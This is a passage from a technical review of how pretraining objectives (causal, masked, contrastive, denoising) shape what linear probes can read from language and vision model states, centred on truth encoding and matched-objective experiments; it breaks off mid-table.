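The paper's simplest model has a single Transformer layer that attends equally to all tokens so far. A normalisation step then divides each state by its length. Training changes only one matrix, which sets what each token adds to the states that attend to it. Each word has two coordinates, one for its presence in the input and one for its score as the next token.

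After training, a subject subtracts its own input coordinate and adds the output coordinate of its correct attribute. An attribute adds the input coordinate of the subject it belongs to and subtracts its own output coordinate. If each added or subtracted term has size 1, the two examples below give very different sums.

- "France Paris": (−France + Paris) + (France − Paris) = 0
- "France Rome": (−France + Paris) + (Italy − Rome), which has a squared length of 4

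In the true statement, the retrieved attribute and the observed one cancel. In the false statement, four separate contributions remain.

The state at the attribute also holds a 1 for the attribute and a 1 for its position. Attention averages over two tokens, so it halves the sum and reduces its squared length from 4 to 1. The full state therefore has a squared length of 2 for the true statement and 3 for the false one. After normalisation, the position coordinate is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in the true case and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 in the false case. A linear probe that reads only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, can classify every pair correctly.

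Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can tell matching subject-attribute pairs from mismatched ones before normalisation. At that stage, the state is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute, so telling the pairs apart is an exclusive-or problem.

The model uses the difference in length when it predicts the second attribute. After a false statement, the state at x′ is longer, so normalisation shrinks the scores of all next tokens and the prediction becomes less confident. The attribute retrieved for the first subject also remains in the state, where it scores as high as the correct second attribute. After a true statement, the state is shorter and the correct attribute's score exceeds the others by a wider margin.

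### Memorisation first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained attention-only models with one to three layers, training every parameter, including the attention pattern. In the main experiment, with one layer, 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, the model learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it predicted the correct attribute on over 99% of true examples. It also gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 on false examples, so it was not yet using the truth bit. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, truth abruptly became linearly readable, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false statements.

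The sizes of the two reductions in loss fit this order. Guessing among 512 attributes gives a loss of 9 bits. Memorising the facts reduces it by about 8.8 bits, compared with 0.08 for inferring the truth bit. The model also has to learn the facts before it can detect a mismatch.

As in the simpler model, the probe worked only after normalisation. The result held for other values of ρ, up to 0.999, although truth became readable later when falsehoods were rarer. Depth affected where truth was readable. In four of five three-layer models, the state at the first attribute encoded truth, and a later layer copied it to the second subject. In one-layer models, the second subject's state usually combined the first pair directly, so a probe at the first attribute did much worse.

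### When every training statement is true

At ρ = 1 there are no false examples, and H₂(1) = 0, so inferring truth does not reduce the prediction loss. The simple model still learned to separate true statements from false ones it had never seen, but the fully trained model did not.

The attention pattern explains most of this difference. The simple model must attend equally to all tokens, so information about the first pair always enters the state that predicts y′. That information is useless when every statement is true, and it interferes with the prediction. Training reduces the interference by making matching subjects and attributes cancel. A false pair doesn't cancel, so it can be detected even though the loss never rewarded detecting it.

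The fully trained model can remove the interference by attending only to x′. Ravfogel and colleagues show that the gradient on true examples pushes attention toward this solution, which leaves no information about the first pair in the state for a probe to read. When some examples are false, the first pair helps predict y′, so attending to it remains useful. But they note that their analysis doesn't explain why truth encoding still develops when attention is trainable and ρ is below 1.

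### Tests on natural language

The next experiment replaced the artificial tokens with sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as where someone was born or which language they speak. Ravfogel and colleagues made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then joined two sentences that were both true or both false. Small Transformers with ordinary feedforward layers, trained on these pairs with ρ = 0.99, went through the same two phases. By the end of training, a linear probe could separate true from false almost perfectly in the final layer. Each model learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether one direction would work for both birthplaces and languages.

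They then tested Llama 3 8B, a released causal model, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct language was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. The hypothesis predicts this drop, but we would also expect it from any model that continues the pattern in its prompt.

A linear probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the mean state of false sentences from the mean state of true ones and added three times the difference to all states at layer 11. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences, so this direction affects the model's output.

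However, the direction came from the same kind of fact it was tested on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth directions specific to one domain steered models better than general ones. One explanation it offers is that a probe can find a general direction by combining several specific ones, while only the specific ones influence the output. A general truth probe could then be useful for monitoring even if adding its direction to the model's states had little effect on the output.

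Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the two phases in ordinary pretraining using saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open causal model. Between steps 3,000 and 60,000, the share of facts the model completed correctly rose from 24% to 77%, and the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.80. The phases overlapped much more than in the small models, perhaps because pretraining keeps introducing new facts. They found no sign that normalisation made truth linear in Pythia. The signal built up gradually over many layers, so a large model may encode truth differently from the toy model.

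Other work supports the broader claim that truth encoding depends on learned facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 for probes on a randomly initialised Llama 3.1 8B and 1.0 for probes on the pretrained version. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which covers 14 small models, found that the larger the share of facts a model couldn't produce, the worse a single truth direction performed relative to a full linear probe.

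### The same data under other objectives

Ravfogel and colleagues trained only causal models. The savings below are inferences from their artificial data, not findings from their paper. These inferences assume that A is large and that the model has memorised the facts.

| Objective and task | Saving at ρ = 0.5 | Saving at ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: predict y′ from x, y and x′ | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
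| Masked: predict any one token from the other three | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Masked, 15% of tokens hidden: average per hidden token | 0.61 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Text diffusion: total per example | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Contrastive: match two statements that share T | Up to 1 bit | Up to 0.08 bits |
| Contrastive: match two statements with independent truth values | 0 | 0 |
| Squared-error denoising: restore a fully destroyed y′ | 0.25 (squared error) | 0.0099 (squared error) |

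A masked model that sees "France Paris Italy □" makes the same prediction as the causal model, so inferring the truth bit reduces its loss by the same amount, H₂(ρ). The reduction is the same when the blank is anywhere else. In "France □ Italy Rome", for example, the correct second pair makes "Paris" almost certain. If a second token is missing, the model either can't check the other pair or has no partner for the token it must predict, so inferring the truth bit no longer reduces the loss. When training hides each token with probability 0.15, the other three tokens are all visible 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time.

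In text diffusion, the other three tokens are all visible with probability (1 − t)³ at noise level t, which averages ¼ over all noise levels. The 1/t weight in the loss cancels the probability t that the token itself is hidden. Each of the four tokens therefore contributes a quarter of H₂(ρ). On these data, inferring truth lowers the total loss by the same amount under both objectives, but the causal model's reduction comes entirely from the last token.

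This could affect which position to probe. The causal model needs the truth bit at x′, a visible token, whereas a masked or diffusion model needs it at the blank. A probe on a complete sentence reads only visible tokens, so a fairer test would add a blank after the statement and probe the state there.

A model can make all of these gains without representing truth along a single direction. A false first statement lowers the log-odds of "Rome" after "Italy" and of "Madrid" after "Spain", which are different quantities. In the toy model, normalisation supplied the common direction. Masked Transformers also have normalisation layers, so the same cancellation could develop in them. BERT's random replacements add another incentive, because detecting that "Rome" doesn't fit "France" helps the model predict the original word, even when the text contains only one statement.

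What a contrastive model encodes depends on how its training pairs are chosen. Suppose the two views are the two statements from one example. They share only the truth bit, so at the optimum the vectors would encode truth and could drop the subjects and attributes. That would be ideal for a truth probe, but training might never reach that optimum, because the model would have to learn all the facts from whether two statements share a truth value. A causal model's objective, by contrast, separately and strongly rewards memorising the facts. If the views' truth values were independent, the contrastive model could drop truth without increasing its loss.

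A shared truth value is necessary but not sufficient for a gain. Two paraphrases of "The capital of France is Rome" are both false, but a network can match them by their subject and attribute without checking whether Rome is the capital of France.

Under squared error, if each attribute is a one-hot vector, inferring T reduces the expected error for a destroyed y′ by ρ(1 − ρ). This reduction shrinks faster than H₂(ρ) as falsehoods become rare, and it is almost zero when the noise is mild.

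### "True" means frequent in training

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the "correct" attribute in the artificial data is the one that appears most often with a subject. If most of the training text repeated a myth, the same process would lead the model to memorise the myth and mark corrections as false.

The artificial falsehoods are also random, while real ones are often consistent. If false examples instead gave each subject a fixed wrong attribute, inferring T would still save H₂(ρ). But at ρ = 0.5 the data would be symmetrical and would not show which set of attributes was true.

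Experiments on model outputs support this. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained causal models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability it assigned to the correct and possible wrong solutions. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. The small shortfall from 50% came mostly from the false solutions being shorter. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. However, models preferred the correct solution over one false rule of a different kind at equal frequency, so making errors consistent doesn't always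 remove the preference for correct solutions.

Ordinary truth datasets make it hard to separate truth from frequency. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) used next-token probabilities to estimate how familiar models were with different kinds of statement, and found that true statements were the most familiar on average. A probe could therefore score well on such a dataset by detecting familiarity. A better test would compare common myths with obscure facts, because there the false statements are the more frequent ones.

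The truth bit in these data also describes a whole passage, so its value could change with context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B, a chat model, using basic questions about science and the model itself. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discussed its own consciousness. For questions on that topic, answers labelled false then scored as more factual than those labelled true. Scores for the basic questions stayed roughly the same.

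## Controlled experiments: text models that differ in the objective

The theory gives reasons to expect differences between objectives but doesn't predict their size. Researchers can measure these differences by training several models with the same data, architecture and training budget, and changing only the objective. Some researchers then freeze the models and fit probes to their states. Others fine-tune the models, training all the weights further on a new task. The same models can rank in opposite orders under the two methods.

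### How a token's state changes with depth

In an early comparison of this kind, Voita and colleagues (2019) trained three six-layer Transformers from the same initial weights on the same English sentences. One model predicted the next word, one filled in masked words, and one translated the sentences into German. The translation model used a decoder to write the German, but the researchers examined only its encoder, which read the English sentence with attention in both directions. They repeated the experiment with English–French data and with 2.5 million to 38 million sentence pairs, and the patterns stayed the same.

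Instead of fitting probes, they measured how the states of individual tokens changed from layer to layer. At each layer, they collected 5 million states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar states. They then estimated the mutual information between the cluster c and the token x:

I = Σ p(c, x) log₂ [p(c, x) / (p(c) p(x))],

where the sum covers every pairing of a cluster with a token. This is the number of bits that the cluster reveals about the token. If each cluster contained the states of only one token, I would equal the whole uncertainty about the token, which is at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. If every cluster contained the same mixture of tokens, I would be 0.

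In the causal model, information about the current token fell steadily with depth, while information about the next token rose. In the translation encoder, information about the current token fell much less, probably because the decoder needs it to translate the sentence. In the masked model, information about the current token fell in the lower layers and rose again in the top two. To find out what those two layers compute, Voita and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, as in BERT's training. Information about the random token then fell with depth, and information about the original token rose. The top layers of a masked model therefore hold its prediction for each position, which normally matches the visible word.

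The researchers also took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 common words, found the nearest neighbours of each occurrence's state at the same layer, and counted how many shared a given property, such as the previous or next word. In the causal model, neighbours in deeper layers were less likely to share the previous word and more likely to share the next word. In the masked model, the proportion of neighbours that shared an adjacent word peaked at layer 2 and then declined.

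Grammatical information changed across layers in a similar way. Voita and colleagues gave each word a supertag, which lists the phrases that the word combines with on each side. In "The sheep eats hay", the tag for "eats" lists a subject on the left and an object on the right. The causal model's states first grouped by the left part of the tag. In higher layers, this grouping weakened and grouping by the right part strengthened. In the masked model, grouping by the full tag weakened towards the top layers.

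They compared whole models using canonical correlation analysis. Given two sets of states h and h′ for the same tokens, this method finds the weights a and b for which a · h and b · h′ have the highest correlation, then repeats the search for further directions uncorrelated with those already found. A weighted average of these correlations gives a similarity score, which is 1 if the two sets are linear transformations of each other and 0 if they have no linear relation.

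Changing the objective lowered the similarity far more than changing the random initialisation did. The masked model and the translation encoder were more similar to each other than either was to the causal model. Voita and colleagues suggest this may be because both networks attend to the whole sentence, or because both must represent the current word instead of the next one. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. The models also differed in training time, as the masked model ran for a million steps and the others ran until they converged.

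Clusters and nearest neighbours depend mostly on the directions in which states vary most, so they can miss a property that a linear probe would find. Suppose a state has 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates with a variance of 1, and one more that is +1 for plural words and −1 for singular ones. A linear probe can read grammatical number perfectly from the last coordinate. But the squared distance between two states averages about 200, with a standard deviation of about 28, and a difference in number adds only 4. Many of a state's nearest neighbours will therefore differ from it in number.

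There is some evidence that trained probes follow the same pattern. Voita and colleagues cite earlier work on recurrent networks that probed each layer for phrase structure. Probe performance rose with depth and then fell in a language model, but kept rising up to the top layer in a translation encoder.

### Five objectives, nine properties

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these findings. They pretrained BERT's 12-layer network on books and Wikipedia articles with five different tasks:

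- **Masked:** predict masked tokens, as in BERT.
- **Altered words:** detect tokens that the researchers had shuffled within the text or replaced at random.
- **First character:** predict only the first character of a masked token.
- **Character code:** add up the numerical codes of a masked token's characters and predict the remainder after division by 5.
- **Random labels:** predict which of five labels the researchers had assigned to a masked token at random.

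They fitted a small neural network to the state of BERT's summary token at every layer. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy at its best layer for six of their nine properties. The scores for an untrained BERT come from earlier work they cite.

| Property | Masked | Altered words | First character | Character code | Random labels | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
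| Main phrases in the sentence | 76.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 55.2 |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| Number of the subject | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Number of the object | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| Whether a noun or verb was replaced | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |

In the paper's text, 83.6% is given as masked prediction's score for main phrases, but in its tables this score is for the altered-words task. Masked prediction scored highest on only two of the nine properties, sentence length and replaced words. Alajrami and Aletras conclude that training data and model size could matter more than the objective.

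However, the character-code task is less arbitrary than it looks, because its labels can depend on grammatical number. In "The sheep □ eating its hay", the codes of "is" add up to 220, which leaves a remainder of 0, while those of "are" add up to 312, which leaves 2. A model can therefore predict the label better if it encodes whether the subject is singular. The same information helps with masked prediction, so it isn't surprising that the two models score alike.

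Nothing in the text helps a model predict random labels, so the best it can do is give each label a probability of 20%. Yet the probe for subject number scored 7 points higher on the random-label model than on an untrained BERT. In an eight-layer network, the random-label model reached 84.3% for subject number, compared with 86.7% for the masked model, and its 85.7% for object number was the highest of all five models. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the model learns which words occur together, but learning this wouldn't help it predict random labels.

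The random-label model may have done so much worse in the larger network because its learning rate there was a twentieth of the masked model's. In the eight-layer network, both models used the same rate. The 13-point gap in subject number in the table may therefore be due as much to the learning rate as to the objective.

Detecting a replaced noun or verb is the closest of these tasks to detecting a falsehood, since a false sentence like "Rome is in Spain" also contains a wrong noun. The objective made a larger difference on this task. The masked model's probe scored 11.7 points above the 50% expected from guessing, while the character-code model's probe scored 4.0 points above it. One plausible reason is that the character-code model's five-way label carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits about the hidden word, so the model learns much less about which word fits.

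### Larger differences at a fixed layer

The models differ more in how readability changes with depth than in readability at their best layers. The table below gives accuracy for three of the properties at fixed layers.

| Property and layer | Masked | Altered words | First character | Character code | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words, layer 5 | 59.8 | 80.7 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
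| Swapped words, layer 11 | 86.5 | 91.2 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| Sentence length, layer 2 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 93.6 |
| Sentence length, layer 12 | 73.9 | 90.1 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 93.6 |
| Object number, layer 10 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 69.9 |
| Object number, layer 12 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 70.2 |

Probes for swapped words score 31 points higher on the altered-words model than on the first-character model at layer 5, but only 6 points higher at layer 11. A researcher who probed only layer 5 might wrongly conclude that the first-character model does not encode word order.

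The masked model's scores also fall more than the other models' towards the top layers. Its score for sentence length falls by 22 points between layers 2 and 12, and its score for object number falls by 5 points over the last two layers, where the character-code model's object-number score doesn't change. This fits with what Voita and colleagues found, that the top layers of a masked model turn its states into predictions of particular words. Each layer applies the same weights at every position, so the summary token's state may change in a similar way, even though it isn't one of the predicted words.

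The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both, the objective strongly affects the depth at which a property is readable. Alajrami and Aletras found small differences in the best scores, but all five of their models attended in both directions, so they didn't compare causal with masked models, where the earlier study found a large difference. They also used a small neural network as their probe, which can learn non-linear combinations like the exclusive-or. It may therefore give similar scores to two models that differ in what a linear probe can read.

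### Frozen and fine-tuned models

Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) compared causal and masked models, both frozen and fine-tuned, in *Two Stacks Are Better Than One*. They trained five models on the same text in six languages: a causal model, a masked model, a causal model that wrote each sentence followed by its translation, and two models with a separate encoder and decoder, one that restored damaged text and one that translated. They then trained classifiers on the last hidden states, or on the encoder's output in the models that had one. The table gives the accuracy for English parts of speech.

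| Model | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 69.1 | 91.7 |
| Causal, with translations | 63.0 | 91.7 |
| Masked | 37.9 | 96.0 |
| Encoder-decoder, denoising | 78.9 | 92.4 |
| Encoder-decoder, translation | 92.2 | 96.0 |

The causal model scored 31 points higher than the masked model when both were frozen, but 4 points lower after fine-tuning. The order reversed in all six languages. The translation encoder's high frozen score is consistent with the earlier finding that translation states retain word identity up to the top layer.

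The masked model's frozen score is suspiciously low. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored far higher even on an untrained network, apparently by recognising individual words, and the visible word should also be easy to recognise from a masked model's last layer. The classifier may have failed to fit the data well in ten passes at a fixed learning rate.

Another result supports this suspicion. In finding names in Arabic text, the frozen masked model scored 84.29% with no variation across five runs, and one of the fine-tuned causal models got the same result. This would happen if both classifiers labelled every word as not part of a name.

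Li and colleagues also pretrained each model only once and read only the final layer. Their results show that models can rank differently when frozen than when fine-tuned, but the results are weak evidence that the states of causal models are more readable in general.

Larger comparisons have relied on fine-tuning. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, using 100 billion tokens of English web text in the standard setup. They fine-tuned every model with bidirectional attention for at most 1,000 steps per task. The table gives average scores for the billion-parameter models, where masked training hid 40% of tokens. Each row uses the usual measure for its task, scaled from 0 to 100.

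| Task | Masked | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences and sentence pairs | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Finding names | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Extracting answers from a passage | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieving documents | 80.0 | 78.7 |

The causal models learned faster at first. After 2,000 steps, the 610-million-parameter causal model scored 73.6 on classification and the masked one scored 68.2. After 40,000 steps, the masked model scored 86.4 and the causal model 83.5. Causal prediction computes a loss on every token, which may explain the early lead, but it doesn't train a model to use the words that come after a token.

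Fine-tuning with attention in both directions probably makes the causal models look worse than they are. In MNLI, one of the classification tasks, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The causal model with a billion parameters scored 71.9%, below the 74.6% of the one with 210 million. The larger model is unlikely to have learned less in pretraining, so part of its shortfall probably comes from the short fine-tuning.

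*Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, by Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), gives another reason to think so. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a causal model with 2 billion parameters, with attention in both directions and no masked pretraining, and it scored 91.1% on MNLI. Gemma is larger and had different training data, so this isn't a matched comparison, but it shows that causal pretraining doesn't prevent a high score.

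Suganthan and colleagues also varied how they read the model's states. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the fine-tuned model scored an average of 89.4 with attention in both directions. With causal attention, it scored 88.6 when they read the last token and 84.5 when they averaged over all tokens. The way they combined the states therefore mattered more than the direction of attention, even though the model could adapt during fine-tuning.

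*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci et al., 2025) reports the most closely matched comparison at a large scale. Its Ettin models are encoder-decoder pairs, each made up of two separate models, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion training tokens. The models in each pair differ only in the objective and the direction of attention. On MNLI, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2% and the 400-million-parameter decoder scored 88.2%. Decoders did better on average in tests designed for text generators, but encoders scored higher on some multiple-choice tests, such as the science questions in ARC (35.6% against 33.6% at 400 million parameters).

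Fine-tuning results show how well a model adapts to a task, not what a probe can read from its existing states. A falsehood detector has to work on the model as it is, so results from frozen models are more relevant. The Ettin models would suit a large comparison of frozen models because Weller and colleagues released 236 checkpoints of each model and the training data in order.

### Changing the objective during training

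A model can switch objectives during pretraining. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of steps, a model that spent the first quarter on causal prediction and the rest on masked prediction did better after fine-tuning than one that used masked prediction throughout.

They also trained a finished causal model and a finished masked one for another 22,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens, using masked prediction for both. The model that started as causal was then clearly better at classification and kept its lead in finding names. It roughly matched the other model in answering questions and retrieving documents.

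Weller and colleagues got the opposite result with Ettin. They trained the finished decoders for 50 billion tokens with masked prediction and attention in both directions, but the converted models remained worse than the original encoders. At 400 million parameters, the converted decoder scored 41.4 in document retrieval and the encoder 42.2. Conversion hardly improved the decoders' MNLI scores. Encoders converted to causal prediction also scored lower than the original decoders, by more than 6 points at a billion parameters.

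Weller and colleagues suggest that the result of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues depends on a small training budget, which favours causal prediction because models learn faster with it at first. Masked training also made up about a third of the converted model's total training tokens in the Gisserot-Boukhlef experiment, but only about 2.4% in Ettin. That may be too little to change a model already trained on 2 trillion tokens. Weller and colleagues also had their model predict each masked token from the state at the previous position, to stay closer to causal prediction, and this may have affected the outcome.

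Touchent and de la Clergerie looked more directly at how changing the objective affects a model's states. They started from masked encoders for French and English and continued training them on biomedical text. They trained one copy with masked prediction throughout, and the other with causal prediction for most of the training, followed by a final phase of masked prediction a tenth as long. Both copies were trained on the same data and ended up as masked encoders.

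After fine-tuning, the smaller French model averaged 61.6 on eight biomedical tasks with the detour and 58.9 without it. The gains in English were only 0.3 to 0.8 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the smaller gains to the English model's original training data, which probably already contained biomedical text.

Their results with frozen models are more relevant to probes. A linear probe trained to classify French clinical cases scored 39.9 on the model with the detour and 32.8 on the model without it. This 7.1-point gap is larger than the 4.0-point gap on the same task after fine-tuning.

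A retrieval test measured how well a probe could detect an invented medical fact inserted into a document of 512 to 8,192 tokens. The encoders were frozen, and the probe was trained on the summary token's state. Accuracy was 62.2% with the detour and 51.6% for the masked model without it, and the gap was largest when the fact was in the middle of the document. The probe had to choose between two answers, so if both were equally common, the masked model's score was close to guessing. On the longest documents, the masked model scored only 43%. The fact was hard to detect even with the detour.

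To find which layers the causal phase had changed, the researchers compared states with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1, and used two masked models with different random seeds as a control. In layers 0 to 7 of the 22-layer model, the difference between the objectives was 5 to 44 times as large as the difference between the seeds. In the middle and upper layers, the two differences were about the same size.

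To test whether the changes in the low layers caused the improvement, Touchent and de la Clergerie froze some of the layers during training:

| Frozen layers | Phase | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6 |
| 0–7 | Causal | 59.3 |
| 8–14 | Causal | 61.2 |
| 0–7 | Final masked phase | 61.2 |
| None, without the detour | – | 58.9 |

Freezing the low layers during the causal phase removed most of the benefit, and the remaining difference from the model without the detour was not statistically significant. Freezing the middle layers instead had little effect. This is good evidence that the low layers must change during causal training for the model to benefit.

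Those layers don't necessarily contain the readable information. The researchers also copied groups of layers from the finished detour model into the other model and repeated the linear probe on clinical cases. Copying the low layers lowered the score from 32.8 to 31.9, and copying the middle layers raised it to 35.3. The layers had adapted to each other during training, so no single group accounted for most of the benefit.

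The effect of the causal phase persisted after the model returned to masked prediction. The overall divergence between the two models' states (1 minus their similarity) settled at about 56.5% and changed by only 0.6 points over 8 billion further tokens of masked training. But two masked models with different seeds diverged by 49.7%, so the lasting effect outside the low layers was modest.

Touchent and de la Clergerie ran a rougher test of the reverse detour by training a small causal Gemma model with masked prediction and then returning it to causal prediction. The final divergence was 26.3%, compared with 67.2% for the larger French encoder after its causal detour. They suggest that causal training overwrites earlier changes more strongly because it computes a loss on every token, whereas the encoder's final masked phase did so on only 15%. But the two models came from different families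 and were trained on different languages, so the comparison can't establish this.

A model's final objective does not fully describe its training. Two encoders with the same architecture, biomedical data and final objective differed by 7 points under a linear probe because one had also been trained on causal prediction. Comparisons with diffusion language models have the same problem when developers initialize those models from the weights of a causal model.

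### Contrastive training of text encoders

Developers often add contrastive training after an encoder's masked or causal pretraining. The most direct way to measure how this changes what linear probes can read would be to probe one encoder for the same properties before and after the contrastive training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left contrastive post-training out of their comparison because of its cost and the extra factors they would have had to control.

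Their retrieval results give some indirect evidence. Before testing retrieval, they fine-tuned the models on search queries and relevant passages with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss. The billion-parameter masked and causal models then differed by only 1.3 points on average, compared with about 5.5 in classification and 26 in question answering. Contrastive training may have made the models more alike, but retrieval may also depend less on the original objective. On long documents, the masked model still led 60.5 to 56.5.

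A good retrieval score is also weak evidence of whether truth is readable. The unrelated passages in this experiment came from the same batch of 32 examples, and in a random batch, a network can usually find the right passage by its topic. A passage that places Rome in Italy would rarely appear in the same batch as one that places it in Spain, so the loss would rarely depend on which one is true. Contrastive training of this kind could therefore make truth harder to read without lowering the retrieval score.

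Researchers could change this incentive by adding a false version of each correct passage to the batch. The network would then have to give the true and false versions different vectors, but it might do so by matching details in the query instead of learning a general distinction between truth and falsehood. To test whether it learned the general distinction, researchers could train the encoder with and without the false passages, and probe it on statements from new topics before and after each training run.

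## Controlled experiments: image and speech models

Researchers have compared contrastive training with masked and denoising training far more closely in images than in text. Most of the models they compare share one architecture, the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a photograph into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The models are usually trained on ImageNet-1K, which contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual test is whether a linear probe can predict the class of a new photograph, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

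The comparisons are not perfectly matched, because each method has its own augmentations (random changes to the training photographs). Contrastive methods usually crop photographs and alter their colours, while masked methods mostly just crop them. These changes are effectively part of a contrastive model's objective, since they determine which properties the model can discard.

### Frozen and fine-tuned models rank differently

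MoCo v3 is a contrastive method that matches two altered copies of the same photograph. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides 75% of a photograph's patches. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a smaller decoder reconstructs the missing pixels. Researchers discard the decoder after training and probe the encoder. *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced l-DAE, a denoising counterpart that adds random noise to a compressed version of each patch and restores the original photograph.

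The table gives the three methods' percentage accuracy on ImageNet, for encoders with 86 million parameters (ViT-B) and 304 million (ViT-L).

| Pretraining | ViT-B, linear probe | ViT-B, fine-tuned | ViT-L, linear probe | ViT-L, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (MoCo v3) | 76.7 | 83.2 | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| Masked (MAE) | 68.0 | 83.6 | 75.8 | 85.9 |
| Denoising (l-DAE) | 66.6 | 83.7 | 75.0 | 84.7 |

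The contrastive model has the highest linear-probe score and the lowest fine-tuned score at both sizes. Its probe lead over MAE shrinks from 8.7 points in the smaller network to 1.8 in the larger one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that differences between objectives in small models may not hold in large ones.

Fine-tuned accuracy also depends heavily on the labels. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a ViT-L from scratch on the labelled photographs and reached 82.5%. Their standard MAE, pretrained for half as long as the one in the table, reached 84.9% after fine-tuning and 73.5% with a linear probe. Retraining only the last of its 24 layers raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. MoCo v3 did better than MAE with a linear probe but worse whenever at least one layer was retrained. They conclude that MAE's features are strong but non-linear.

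A later test gives this explanation less support. In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) fitted non-linear probes to the summary token of a frozen ViT-B. The best probe improved MAE's accuracy by only 1.3 points, leaving it far below the contrastive model's. Some of the gain from retraining a layer may therefore come from what that layer learns from the labels. The two experiments used networks of different sizes, though, so they don't settle how much class information MAE holds in non-linear form.

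### Emerald grading with 37 images

Non-linear probes are even harder to interpret on small datasets. Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, trained probes on four frozen ViT-B encoders to grade emeralds by how many flaws they contain. They had 37 photographs in three grades, so they trained each probe on 36 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every photograph. The table shows AUROC averaged over the grades.

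| Input to the probe | Linear (logistic) | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised encoder | 0.768 | 0.604 |
| Contrastive encoder (SigLIP2) | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| Masked encoder (MAE) | 0.636 | 0.713 |
| Self-distillation encoder (DINOv3) | 0.625 | 0.470 |
| Random numbers | 0.474 | 0.689 |

The linear results fit the ImageNet pattern. Hackett and colleagues advise caution about the non-linear results. MAE scored 0.713 with boosted trees, but the same kind of probe scored 0.689 on random numbers unrelated to the photographs, so MAE's score may not be evidence of non-linear information.

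The researchers also edited photographs of the 21 clearest stones to add dark flaws. The linear probe on the contrastive encoder changed its grade for eight of them, and the probe on the MAE encoder changed none. This supports the view that MAE did not represent the flaws linearly. But the encoders were trained on different data, so the objective alone may not explain the difference.

### Where readability peaks

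Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, fitted a linear probe at every layer of two ViT-B encoders, MoCo v3 and SimMIM. SimMIM is a masked model with only a shallow prediction head in place of MAE's decoder. Classification accuracy was higher for SimMIM in the early layers and for MoCo in the later ones. MoCo's accuracy rose with depth, while SimMIM's fell towards the end. SimMIM's best layer was less accurate than MoCo's best layer.

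Park and colleagues suggest that SimMIM's last layers act as a decoder, turning a description of the photograph back into patches. Experiments by He and colleagues support this. They changed one part of MAE at a time, using a ViT-L:

| Version of MAE | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with an 8-layer decoder | 73.5 | 84.9 |
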